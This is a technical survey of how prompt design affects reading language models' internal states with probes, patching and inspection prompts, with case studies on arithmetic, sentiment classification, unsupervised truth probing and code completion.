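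To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's state with the helix vector for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. At "=", the state resembled a helix for the sum, though less closely in Llama3.1-8B. The helix worked less well for other tasks, and on "a*1.5=" and "x-a=0, x=" it did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same size. Results from "a+b=" may therefore not hold even for other simple arithmetic.

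For 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features active at "=". One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, which together give 95. The evidence comes from a replacement model that only approximates Claude, and from a selection of successful cases. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

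These accounts overlap. Claude's representation of a sum's rough size resembles the line in the helix and the neurons that respond to a range of results, and its representation of the last digit resembles the circle with $T = 10$. But the studies use different models and methods as well as different prompts, so prompt wording alone can't explain why they describe addition differently. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

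### Sums in chats, tables and code

People rarely type "calc: 36+59=" into a chatbot, but Lindsey and colleagues found the same set of features when they asked Claude "What is 36+59?" and requested a one-word answer. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references.

In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation doesn't look like a sum or contain 1959, so a researcher who read only the states at visible operands would have missed one of the two numbers.

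Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems for three Llama-3 models, and arranged each prompt so that the answer was the next token. In all three formats, linear probes on Llama-3-8B could first decode the answer reliably at the last token and at about the same layer. The most influential neurons in the later layers also overlapped between formats.

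They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of the shared neurons and not from separate circuits for each format.

However, these neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activity from a successful run largely copies the answer. That alone could explain the high success rate, and the repair would work just as well if the model had misread the word problem in an earlier layer. According to Naganna and colleagues, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last token in plain sums but fails on word problems and code. The formats may therefore share the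 last part of the calculation but differ in how the numbers get there. If so, "=" or its equivalent is a good place to look for the result in any format, but the best place to look for the operands may depend on the format.

### Two sums as a matched pair

A researcher can find out where a model uses the second number by running it on "36+59=" and "36+52=". She saves the states from the first run, inserts them one at a time into the second, and checks whether the answer moves from 88 towards 95. The states at "36" and "+" are the same in both runs, so only states inserted at the second number or at "=" can change the answer.

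A patch at the second number tests whether the model still takes information from that position. In an early layer, the patch has almost the same effect as typing 59 instead of 52, so the answer should become 95. Finding the layer where the patch stops working is more useful. By then, attention has presumably copied the number to "=". In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the heads that do this are in layers 9 to 14.

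A patch at "=" tests whether information about the changed number has arrived there. It should have no effect in the first layers, where the state mostly represents the equals sign, and after the last layer it must make the model output 95. In the layers between, a successful patch does not show whether the state held 59 or 95, since the model could still add 36 to 59 in its remaining layers.

She can separate some of these possibilities by inserting the same state at "=" in "21+52=". If the state carries only the 59 and the model still has to fetch the first number, the answer should be 80. If it carries both numbers or their sum, the answer should be 95. Using a pair of prompts with the same result, such as 36+59 and 41+54, then helps her tell whether the state carries the two numbers or their sum, as in the experiments by Stolfo and colleagues.

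Replacing 59 with 52 also changes the sum's last digit and rough size, and removes the carry. If another model adds as Claude seems to, a patch to a single component might transfer only the last digit, producing an answer near 88 that ends in 5, such as 85. A patch that transfers only the rough size could produce 98. The researcher should therefore record the logits of 85 and 98 too, because the logit difference between 95 and 88 could miss both effects. Using 36+49=85 as the partner for 36+59 keeps the last digit and the carry the same.

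The measure matters here as well. Stolfo and colleagues averaged two relative changes in probability, and both Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues adopted versions of this measure. For a patch from 36+59 into 36+52, it is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(95)-P(95)}{P(95)} + \frac{P(88)-P^*(88)}{P^*(88)}\right],$$

where $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 88 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of 95 from 0.01 to 0.40. The effect is 20. If 95 had started at 0.001, the effect would be 200, although the model ends up in the same place. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis with log probabilities, which are less sensitive to this, and reached the same conclusions.

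### An inspection prompt for the sum

The prompts in this part are illustrations, and none of the arithmetic studies above tested them. Suppose the researcher has saved the state at "=" from "36+59=" and wants a reader to say which number it contains. She could use a token identity prompt with numbers as examples:

*12 → 12; 47 → 47; 83 → 83; x*

If the state contains the sum in a form the reader can use, the reader should write "95". An answer of "36" or "59" would suggest that the state represents one of the operands, and "=" would suggest that it still mostly represents the sign. The examples should not include any of these numbers. They should also not form a series, because after 10, 20 and 30 the reader may write "40" whatever the state contains.

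The prompt "x + 5 =" looks similar but requires the reader to calculate, so a state that works as the number 95 should lead to "100", and one that works as 59 should lead to "64". If the output is another number, the reader may have added wrongly, or the state may contain 95 as an answer the model is about to write, in a form that does not work as an operand. This prompt is useful for testing whether the model can calculate with the stored value, but poor for finding out what the value is.

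The reader may answer "95" to the first prompt even when the state doesn't contain the sum. A state from layer 12 may contain 36 and 59 separately, and a reader that is a copy of the model can add them in its remaining layers. In Llama3-8B, the probes of Nikankin and colleagues could not reliably find the answer in layers well before 16, so a reader that writes "95" for those layers probably did some of the adding itself.

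As a control, the state from "36+52=" should lead to "88". Even if it does, the model may not use the component that the information came from. For example, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two late attention heads in Llama-3-8B that gave a strong signal in the logit lens for sums of three numbers but were causally redundant.

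A question prompt such as "How was x calculated?" is unlikely to reveal the method the model used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This school method does not match the features they found. A reader that receives a hidden state from another run has presumably learned the same textbook explanation, and would repeat it regardless of how the model had calculated the answer.

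For a model with single-digit tokens, one state may not be enough to read the whole answer. The researcher could read the first digit from the state at "=", then extend the source prompt to "36+59=9" and read the second digit from the state at its last token.

### Three answer cues in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 6, 9 and 11, one solution is 6×(11−9+2). In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the game to test whether the wording of a request for an answer affects the internal states they read from the model. They wanted to find different solutions to the same puzzle, so they needed to know which answer an unfinished line of reasoning was leading to.

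The method interrupts Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning, adds a cue such as "Final answer:" and lets the model write an answer. It then averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens. The cue is therefore part of the source prompt, and there is no inspection prompt. The method uses these averages to choose which lines of reasoning to continue, favouring those that lead to different answers.

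The averaged states from three cues had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9516 across 100 unfinished lines of reasoning. The table shows how the full search performed with each cue. Accuracy is the share of the 16 answers per puzzle that are correct, and coverage is the share of the puzzle's distinct solutions that appear among those answers.

| Cue | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Final answer:" | 0.9445 | 0.6913 |
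| "Based on the reasoning so far, the answer is" | 0.9439 | 0.6927 |
| "My current best answer is" | 0.9463 | 0.6952 |

The similarity of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states are when the answers differ, which Fang and colleagues do not report in their test of the cues. Elsewhere in the paper, they report the same average similarity between embeddings of whole responses to the same puzzle, and consider those embeddings too alike to separate different solutions. These embeddings are a different kind of vector, but they show that vectors can have a similarity of 0.95 and still represent different solutions.

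The accuracy figures are also weak evidence, because repeated sampling without any cue already reaches 0.9559, which leaves little room for a good cue to help. Coverage is more informative. Repeated sampling covers 0.6179 of the solutions and the search covers about 0.69 with each of the three cues, so the benefit of the method doesn't seem to depend on the choice of cue.

These results come from one model and one puzzle, and the three cues are similar versions of the same request. The answers are also unusually uniform, since every correct one contains the same four numbers and equals 24. A cue therefore has less influence on them than it might have on answers to an open question, where it could change the length, format or even topic. In Gong and colleagues' tests with unstated concepts, rewording the request mattered much more on a larger model from the same family. Even for simple addition,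 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that putting an instruction before the sum significantly changed how often they got a correct answer.

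## Prompts for classification

In a classification task, a model chooses from a short list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The list makes scoring easy but source prompts harder to design. An arithmetic prompt such as "36+59=" doesn't contain its answer, but a classification prompt often names all the labels before the model chooses one. A state that seems to hold the model's judgement of a film may instead hold the word "positive", an option's letter or its position in the list.

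If "positive" always has the letter A and always comes first, a probe can predict the right answer from the word, the letter or the position, and its accuracy won't show which one it uses. The researcher has to vary the label's wording and position independently of the judgement.

### One review and three source prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents the sentiment of this invented review:

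*The plot is thin, but I laughed from start to finish.*

To classify a review from a language model's internal states, a researcher can prompt the model with the review alone, add a question after it, or put labelled reviews before it. In each case, she trains a probe on the states from many reviews in the same format.

| Source prompt | State to read | What the probe may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| The review alone | The final full stop | Whatever the model represents about the review without being asked |
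| The review, then "Is this review positive or negative? Answer:" | The last colon | The answer the model is about to give, including the label word |
| Two reviews with labels, then this review and an arrow | The last arrow | The label that the examples call for |

If a probe fails on a review alone, the model may still be able to judge the review when the prompt asks it to, as the instruction templates of Zou and colleagues do. Adding the question makes the probe more likely to succeed, but a researcher may then learn little more than she would by reading the model's answer.

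A researcher who includes labelled examples in her prompts can use meaningless labels. Half of the prompts could use "foo" for good reviews and "bar" for bad ones, and the other half could do the reverse. A probe that predicts sentiment equally well in both halves can't be relying on the label word.

The intended property must also be the only one that separates the classes. One prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) labels sentences about an omelet and pancakes "foo", and labels "a wonderful, heartfelt film" and "an absolute joy to read" "bar". The labels could distinguish food from reviews or neutral statements from praise. This ambiguity is harmless in a study of how models copy a pattern, but a probe trained on such prompts might detect food instead of sentiment.

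### Before or after the question

The state at "laughed" is the same in the first two prompts, because a later question can't change it. If the question comes first, every state in the review can reflect it, but the states at "positive" and "negative" in the question can't contain any judgement of the review.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how prompt order affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Across 21 decoder-only models and four datasets, accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, which is close to the accuracy without any passage. The models could still repeat the options accurately when the passage came last.

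When the passage comes last, the final token can attend to both the passage and the options, but the model computes the options' states without access to the passage. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by copying the options' states from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, which raised accuracy to 60.5%. Repeating the options after the passage raised it to 62.8%. A researcher who wants to read a judgement at the label words should likewise put those words after the review.

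Even when the question comes before the text, the judgement may not be in the text's states. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states at layer 16 between base models and their fine-tuned versions. The base and fine-tuned models differed in how well their answers separated two alternatives. With the question first, swapping the text's states transferred at most 22% of this difference. Swapping the states at the few positions after the text, such as "Antwort:" (German for "Answer:"), transferred 42% to 49% in three of four cases and more than 100% in the fourth.

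The text's states may matter more than it appears from these figures. By layer 16, later positions had already received information from the original states in lower layers, and exchanging the states at layer 16 did not remove it. When the question came last, exchanging the text's states at layer 8 did have an effect in one of the two model families.

### Where labelled examples put their information

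A prompt with labelled examples offers more token positions at which to read the model's representations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied how GPT2-XL and GPT-J use such examples to classify sentiment, emotions, news topics and types of question. They proposed that information from the examples gathers at the label words in early layers, and that the model draws on those words in later layers to make its prediction.

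To test the first part, they blocked attention from each label word to the text before it. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' predictions substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking attention from random other words, had little effect. To test the second part, they compared the final token's attention to each label word with the label the model chose. In later layers, the attention predicted the choice with an AUC of about 0.8. This is only a correlation, but replacing the examples with the label words' stored states also reduced performance only slightly.

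*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes these states in more detail. The token just before the label holds an encoding of the example's text, which the model copies to the label word. The state at the label word then combines this encoding with the label's own meaning. A probe on this state could do well by recognising the word "positive", which the researcher put in the prompt. Reading the token before the label avoids this problem, since it comes too early to reflect the label.

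The final arrow, where the model is about to label the new review, can also hold different information in different layers. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) replaced the labels in the examples with symbols and decoded the main directions in the hidden states. The original label words, which the prompt no longer contained, became dominant at layer 24, and the symbols appeared only at layer 45. A researcher may therefore find the judgement in ordinary words at an earlier layer and the symbol the model is about to write at a later one.

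### Option letters and positions

Multiple-choice prompts label each option with a letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B represent the winning option and when they represent its letter. The researchers used school science questions with four options and trained linear probes on the models' internal representations at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (".

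In the training prompts, the letters were always in order, so "C" always labeled the third option. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters, left the options in place, and tested the same probes again. At the line break, probes on middle layers still predicted the position of the chosen option but could no longer predict its letter. Near the answer, probes on late layers predicted the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose an option as soon as they have read the list and attach the letter later.

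A probe at the line break would therefore be a poor choice for predicting the letter, though it would seem to work very well if the researcher never changed the order of the letters.

Patching can separate letter from position too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes pairs of prompts that differ in the position of the answer, the letters or both. Suppose one prompt has options A to D with the right answer first, and its partner has options K to N with the right answer third. The researcher copies a state from the partner into the first prompt. If the state carries the position, the output should change from "A" to "C". If it carries the letter, the output should be "M". If both prompts used the letters A to D, the output would be "C" either way. In *MIB*'s experiments, a method that learns which directions to swap could separate the position from the letter in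 many layers.

### Templates for sentiment

Real reviews differ in length, topic and style as well as sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, removed most of this variation with a template:

*I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is*

They filled the gaps with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones. They then looked for a single direction that separates the model's internal states at positive adjectives from those at negative adjectives. Five methods of finding this direction gave similar results in GPT-2 small.

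To test whether models use the direction, they took pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the state along that direction. They did this on new prompts from the template and on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews labeled by human annotators. The table shows how often the swap reversed Pythia-1.4B's answer at the best layer.

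| How they found the direction | Template | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reverse answers when swapped | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference between class means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction clearly has an effect outside the template, but a much less reliable one. The SST test was also fairly easy, since Tigges and colleagues kept only phrases that the model classified correctly. The trained direction has an advantage because its training objective is close to the test, and they warn that this method may overfit.

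Their second template helps with choosing where to read. In it, one person loves parties and another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The researchers changed John's attitude in Pythia-2.8B's internal values while keeping the attention patterns fixed. Changing the values at the commas alone had about as much effect as changing those at the words before them (37% and 38% of the logit difference).

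The model seems to store a summary at the punctuation mark and to rely on it more over longer distances. In a version with full stops, their effect was 0.29 times that of the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

On SST reviews that contained a comma and were classified correctly by the model, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. In the review about the thin plot, the comma may therefore hold the sentiment of the first clause, which is the opposite of the reviewer's verdict. A probe that reads only the comma could then misclassify the review even if it reads the clause's sentiment correctly.

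Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this with pairs of texts that describe the same event. The pairs vary in polarity and in how the sentiment is used, so the researchers can compare the positive–negative difference across uses. The original template doesn't allow this comparison because it uses sentiment in only one way.

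The text from which researchers take a direction also affects how well the direction works. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers added sentiment directions to a model's states to change its output. A direction fitted on full reviews worked 76% to 100% as well as the difference between the class means. When both directions came from the last token of the prompt being steered, the ratio fell to between 22% and 54%. A comparison of methods can therefore depend on the source text, but the ratio doesn't show which text is the better source, because it falls whether the fitted direction gets worse or the difference between the means gets better.

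### Looking for truth without labels

All the probes above need examples with known labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. They write each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For reviews, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative".
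2. They run the model on both texts and save the states at the last token.
3. They subtract the mean state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". This should remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. They train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

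The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, the probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. With both terms, a pair with $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while two values of 0.5 have a loss of $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for their bias towards one label, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method's accuracy also varied less between prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. When the prompt started with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's did not.

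The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, which requires labels for the test questions.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with $h$ equal to 1 or 0. Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

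$$L = \left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

So a probe that detects this property has a perfect loss. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear one exists for every property. To find out what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to film reviews and ran the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

One experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them equal scores and fail the first part of the loss. The probe must have used the combination of the random word and the label, for instance by giving high scores to "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana".

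A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film and no longer predicted the sentiment of the review. They may not have been detecting her opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the label at the end matches the one in Alice's sentence.

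They also tried wordings that a researcher might choose in good faith. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. The effect was less systematic in other models. Without labels, a researcher has no principled way to tell which wording brings out the model's knowledge.

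Subtracting the means removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge either. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the states contained the right information. Such probes have problems generalising, although *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more consistent truth directions in more capable models.

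A researcher who uses an unsupervised method can run the banana test by adding a random word to her source prompts and checking whether the method detects that word instead of the property she wants.

### Describing a learned classification task

Inspection prompts can also reveal which task a model is performing. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) presents InSPEcT, a method that uses inspection prompts to describe the learned vectors of a soft prompt. The soft prompt is the source, and its vectors make the model classify whatever text follows.

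Their inspection prompt is a description prompt for tasks. It lists a few classification tasks with their labels, separated by vertical bars, and ends with one placeholder for each vector:

*task: label, label | task: label, label, label | x x x x x x x*

One example is "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and another is about spam. None is a task under study. The researchers run the model on the soft prompt, insert the resulting states at the placeholders, and let the model continue. Because wording can affect the result, they use three versions with different examples and average the scores.

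They trained soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors for several tasks and saved them at various points in training. They scored the descriptions in two ways:

- **Class Rate** is the share of the task's labels that the description contains. A description of a sentiment task that mentions "positive" but not "negative" scores 0.5.
- **ROUGE-1** measures how many words the description shares with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the".

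For SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), Subj (subjective and objective sentences) and AGNews (news topics), the best descriptions contained every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One description for SST-2 was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

A model might write this after any list of text classification tasks, whatever the vectors contain. The progress during training is better evidence, because the inspection prompts stayed the same while the descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate. Ramati and colleagues also tried an inspection prompt with no examples and one with nonsense text. The outputs still contained relevant labels, but their formats varied so much that automatic scoring was difficult. The examples therefore seem mainly to supply the format.

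Class Rate does not penalize extra labels. Without examples, one output for AGNews listed all four correct labels (world, business, technology and sports) but also fashion, travel, gadgets and gaming, and it would still get full marks. ROUGE-1 scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings of four graduate students over 218 descriptions.

Longer soft prompts gave better descriptions. Ramati and colleagues suggest that this is because each vector then has to hold fewer features of the task. But a longer soft prompt also means more placeholders, so the improvement could come from giving the reader more states. Inserting only some of the states from a long soft prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

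The method worked poorly on two other tasks. For TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, both the soft prompts and their descriptions were poor, and Ramati and colleagues left the task out of their results. For SST-5, which has five labels from "terrible" to "great", the descriptions often contained only "good", "bad" and "neutral". These descriptions were informative, because the soft prompts they described led the model to label 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad" and only 43.1% "terrible".

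They also used a question prompt, "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the placeholders. The soft prompts came from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Certain words in SNLI are misleadingly common under certain labels. The model tended to overpredict the corresponding label when an output mentioned one of these words, but showed no such bias on average when it did not.

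An accurate description doesn't necessarily work as a prompt. Ramati and colleagues give three examples in which they replaced the learned vectors with the text of a description:

| Task | Description | Accuracy with vectors | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of five news topics | 95% | 8.4% |
| SST-2 | An instruction to identify the sentiment | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | A definition of "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

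Guessing among the four AGNews labels would give about 25% accuracy. The text for this task lists topics without instructions for using them, so the model probably often wrote something other than a label.

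## Prompts for code completion

A researcher can run a program and record the value and type of every variable after each line, which provides ground truth without the human labels usually needed for text such as film reviews. She can also create control prompts by renaming variables or rewriting a loop without changing what the program does, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. These edits can still change how a language model responds.

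### How code differs from ordinary text

A renaming preserves a program's behaviour if it is consistent and one-to-one within each scope, the part of the program where a name is valid. If `width` and `height` both became `x`, for example, the program would compute something else. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) follows this rule and uses random strings as the new names.

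Renaming a program's variables can change a language model's answer even when the program's behavior stays the same. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had models predict the output of short programs. Renaming variables raised the accuracy of CodeGemma, GraniteCode and Llama 3.2 by 3 to 11 percentage points. Loop unrolling, which writes out each pass through a loop as separate lines, lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 points.

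Renaming may change the hidden states less than it changes the answers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) compared states before and after renaming and found little change in the middle layers of two code models. But it measured this by cosine similarity, which can be high even when the answers differ, as in the Game of 24.

Spaces, line breaks and brackets are tokens too. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. Tokenizers may merge several spaces or brackets into one token, so a small edit can shift the position of every later token and misalign a matched pair of prompts.

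The information that determines a completion may be far from it or even come after it. In `def palindrome(s: ...)`, the missing type of `s` depends on the next line, `return s[::-1] == s`. A decoder-only model that reads the code in its normal order can't use that line when it fills the gap. Researchers therefore use models trained to fill in the middle. The prompt gives the code before the gap, then the code after it, and then a marker after which the model writes the missing piece. The model's internal state at this marker can contain information from both sides of the gap.

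The marker has to be a single token to work properly. In the first CodeLlama tests in *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026), the software split the marker into four ordinary tokens. Correcting this mistake improved the probes' accuracy.

### An inspection prompt for a variable's value

The call by Hussein and colleagues in 2024 for source and inspection prompts for code completion remains largely unanswered. Most later work on code uses probes, or patches between two runs on code. Only one study seems to have moved states from code into a separate inspection prompt. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, ran models on short Python programs that end in an unfinished comment. This invented example has the same form:

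```python
total = 1
for turn in range(2):
    total = total + 2
# The value of total is "
```

The answer is 5, and every program in the study has a single-digit answer that the researchers checked by running it. They read the states as follows:

1. They run the model on the whole text and save the state at the last token after each layer.
2. They run the model on the final comment alone, without the program, and replace the state at the last token with the saved one at the same layer.
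3. They subtract the logits that the comment produces with nothing inserted, then take the answer with the highest remaining score.

The subtraction removes the bias toward certain digits that comes from the comment itself. Suppose the inserted state raises the logit of "1" from 11 to 12 and the logit of "5" from 7 to 11. "1" still has the higher raw logit, but the inserted state raised "5" by 4 and "1" by only 1.

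Chen, Guo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same states. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before both methods were right at the same layer. They conclude that the answer first appears in a form that a probe can read, and only later in a form that the model's remaining layers can use. They found a similar gap in all 16 models they tested.

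Part of this gap follows from the definition, because the two methods can't both be right at a layer before the probe is. The probe also predicts one of only ten digits at every layer, so some early successes will be luck. The main findings held when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row, but a probe that keeps predicting a common digit could also meet this requirement. In about a quarter of cases, the inspection prompt gave the right answer before the probe did.

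Inserting the states into a different, neutral prompt and letting the model choose any token gives better evidence. Depending on the type of program, the model gave the right answer for 3% to 18% of states from just before the layer where both methods succeed, and for 20% to 44% of states from that layer. So something about the state changes at that layer, but the model still failed to give the answer for most states in the new prompt, which suggests that the wording of the inspection prompt matters.

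The original inspection prompt also repeats the end of the source prompt, so the reader only has to finish a sentence the model had already begun. This prompt is a good test of whether the answer is ready at that point, but it would not reveal what value the model represents for `total` halfway through the loop.

The researchers also paired each loop with an unrolled version that performs the same updates. The probe found the answer at similar layers in both versions, but the inspection prompt succeeded more often for loops. For programs that update two variables, the researchers then copied the output of two late MLP layers from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's logit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none. Since both versions have the same answer, the copied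 output may simply contain the answer digit.

Reading several layers also showed that the model fails in different ways. In 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps, both methods found the right answer but the model then output a wrong one. With four steps, this rose to 47.5%. When function calls were nested more deeply, more programs had no layer where both methods were right. A researcher who read only the last layer would see a wrong answer in both cases.

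### Using execution to label hidden states

The inspection prompt above covers only the final value, but running a program also shows what its intermediate states should be. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used these states to test whether a model represents the effects of its own code. They trained a small model on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which commands move a robot around a grid. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself, but none of the intermediate grids.

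The researchers then had the model write new programs. After each command, they ran the program so far and recorded the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle. Probes predicted these facts from the model's states with up to 82.3% accuracy.

But if the states only listed the commands so far, a probe could learn to run the program on its own. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and states but changed what the commands mean, so that "turn right", for example, could mean "move forward". They ran the programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the results from the same states. If the states were only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

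| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The drop suggests that the states contain more than a list of commands. However, the two-layer network still reaches 76.1% with meanings that the model never learned, so the most accurate probe probably computes much of the meaning itself instead of reading it from the states. Random labels, as in the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, would not have tested this, because they would also have destroyed the structure of the programs.

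Running the code also gives the correct value of a variable, so a researcher can test whether the model's state contains that value even when the model predicts the wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports this test on six models that track a variable through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would. However, the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's own logits, so the result doesn't show that the states held knowledge missing from the logits. Researchers should therefore check the logits before designing a prompt to extract a value from the states.

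### Following names and values through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model on 17-line programs to see how a value reaches the end of a program. In a shortened version, the lines `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j` come before a query for `w`, and the answer is 2. Other lines, such as `b=j`, are distractors. Every assignment has four tokens, including the line break, so changing a number never shifts the rest of the program.

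The two programs in a matched pair differed only in the number at the start of the chain. States from the changed program were then patched into the original to check whether the model gave the new number. Because the chain runs through different lines from one program to the next, positions were chosen by role, such as "the right-hand side of the second assignment in the chain", instead of by line number.

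In most programs, the model passed the number along the chain. But when the number was on the first line of a program with more than one step, the model tended to copy it straight to the end in an early layer. The model had learned this shortcut because the program generator often put the starting numbers of long chains in early lines. Wu and colleagues used only programs whose number came after the second line when they looked for the attention heads that follow the chain.

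The docstring task of Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had a similar problem. A docstring is a description inside a function, and in the style they used, it lists the arguments in order. If a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring already covers the first two, the next name should be `files`. A four-layer model without MLPs got this right about 75% of the time. It could match `size` in the docstring to `size` in the definition and copy the next name, or it could count lines, so a correct answer doesn't show which method it used.

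To rule out counting, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) added extra arguments to the definition, so that the line number pointed to the wrong name. Accuracy fell to 56%, but the remaining successes were better evidence of matching. The paper then used three corrupted versions of the prompt, which changed the answer in the definition, the arguments before it, or the names in the docstring. Patching showed that information about `size` moves to the comma after it and then to `files`, so reading only the state at `size` would have missed part of the process. The paper reports that the resulting circuit explains only part of the model's behaviour.

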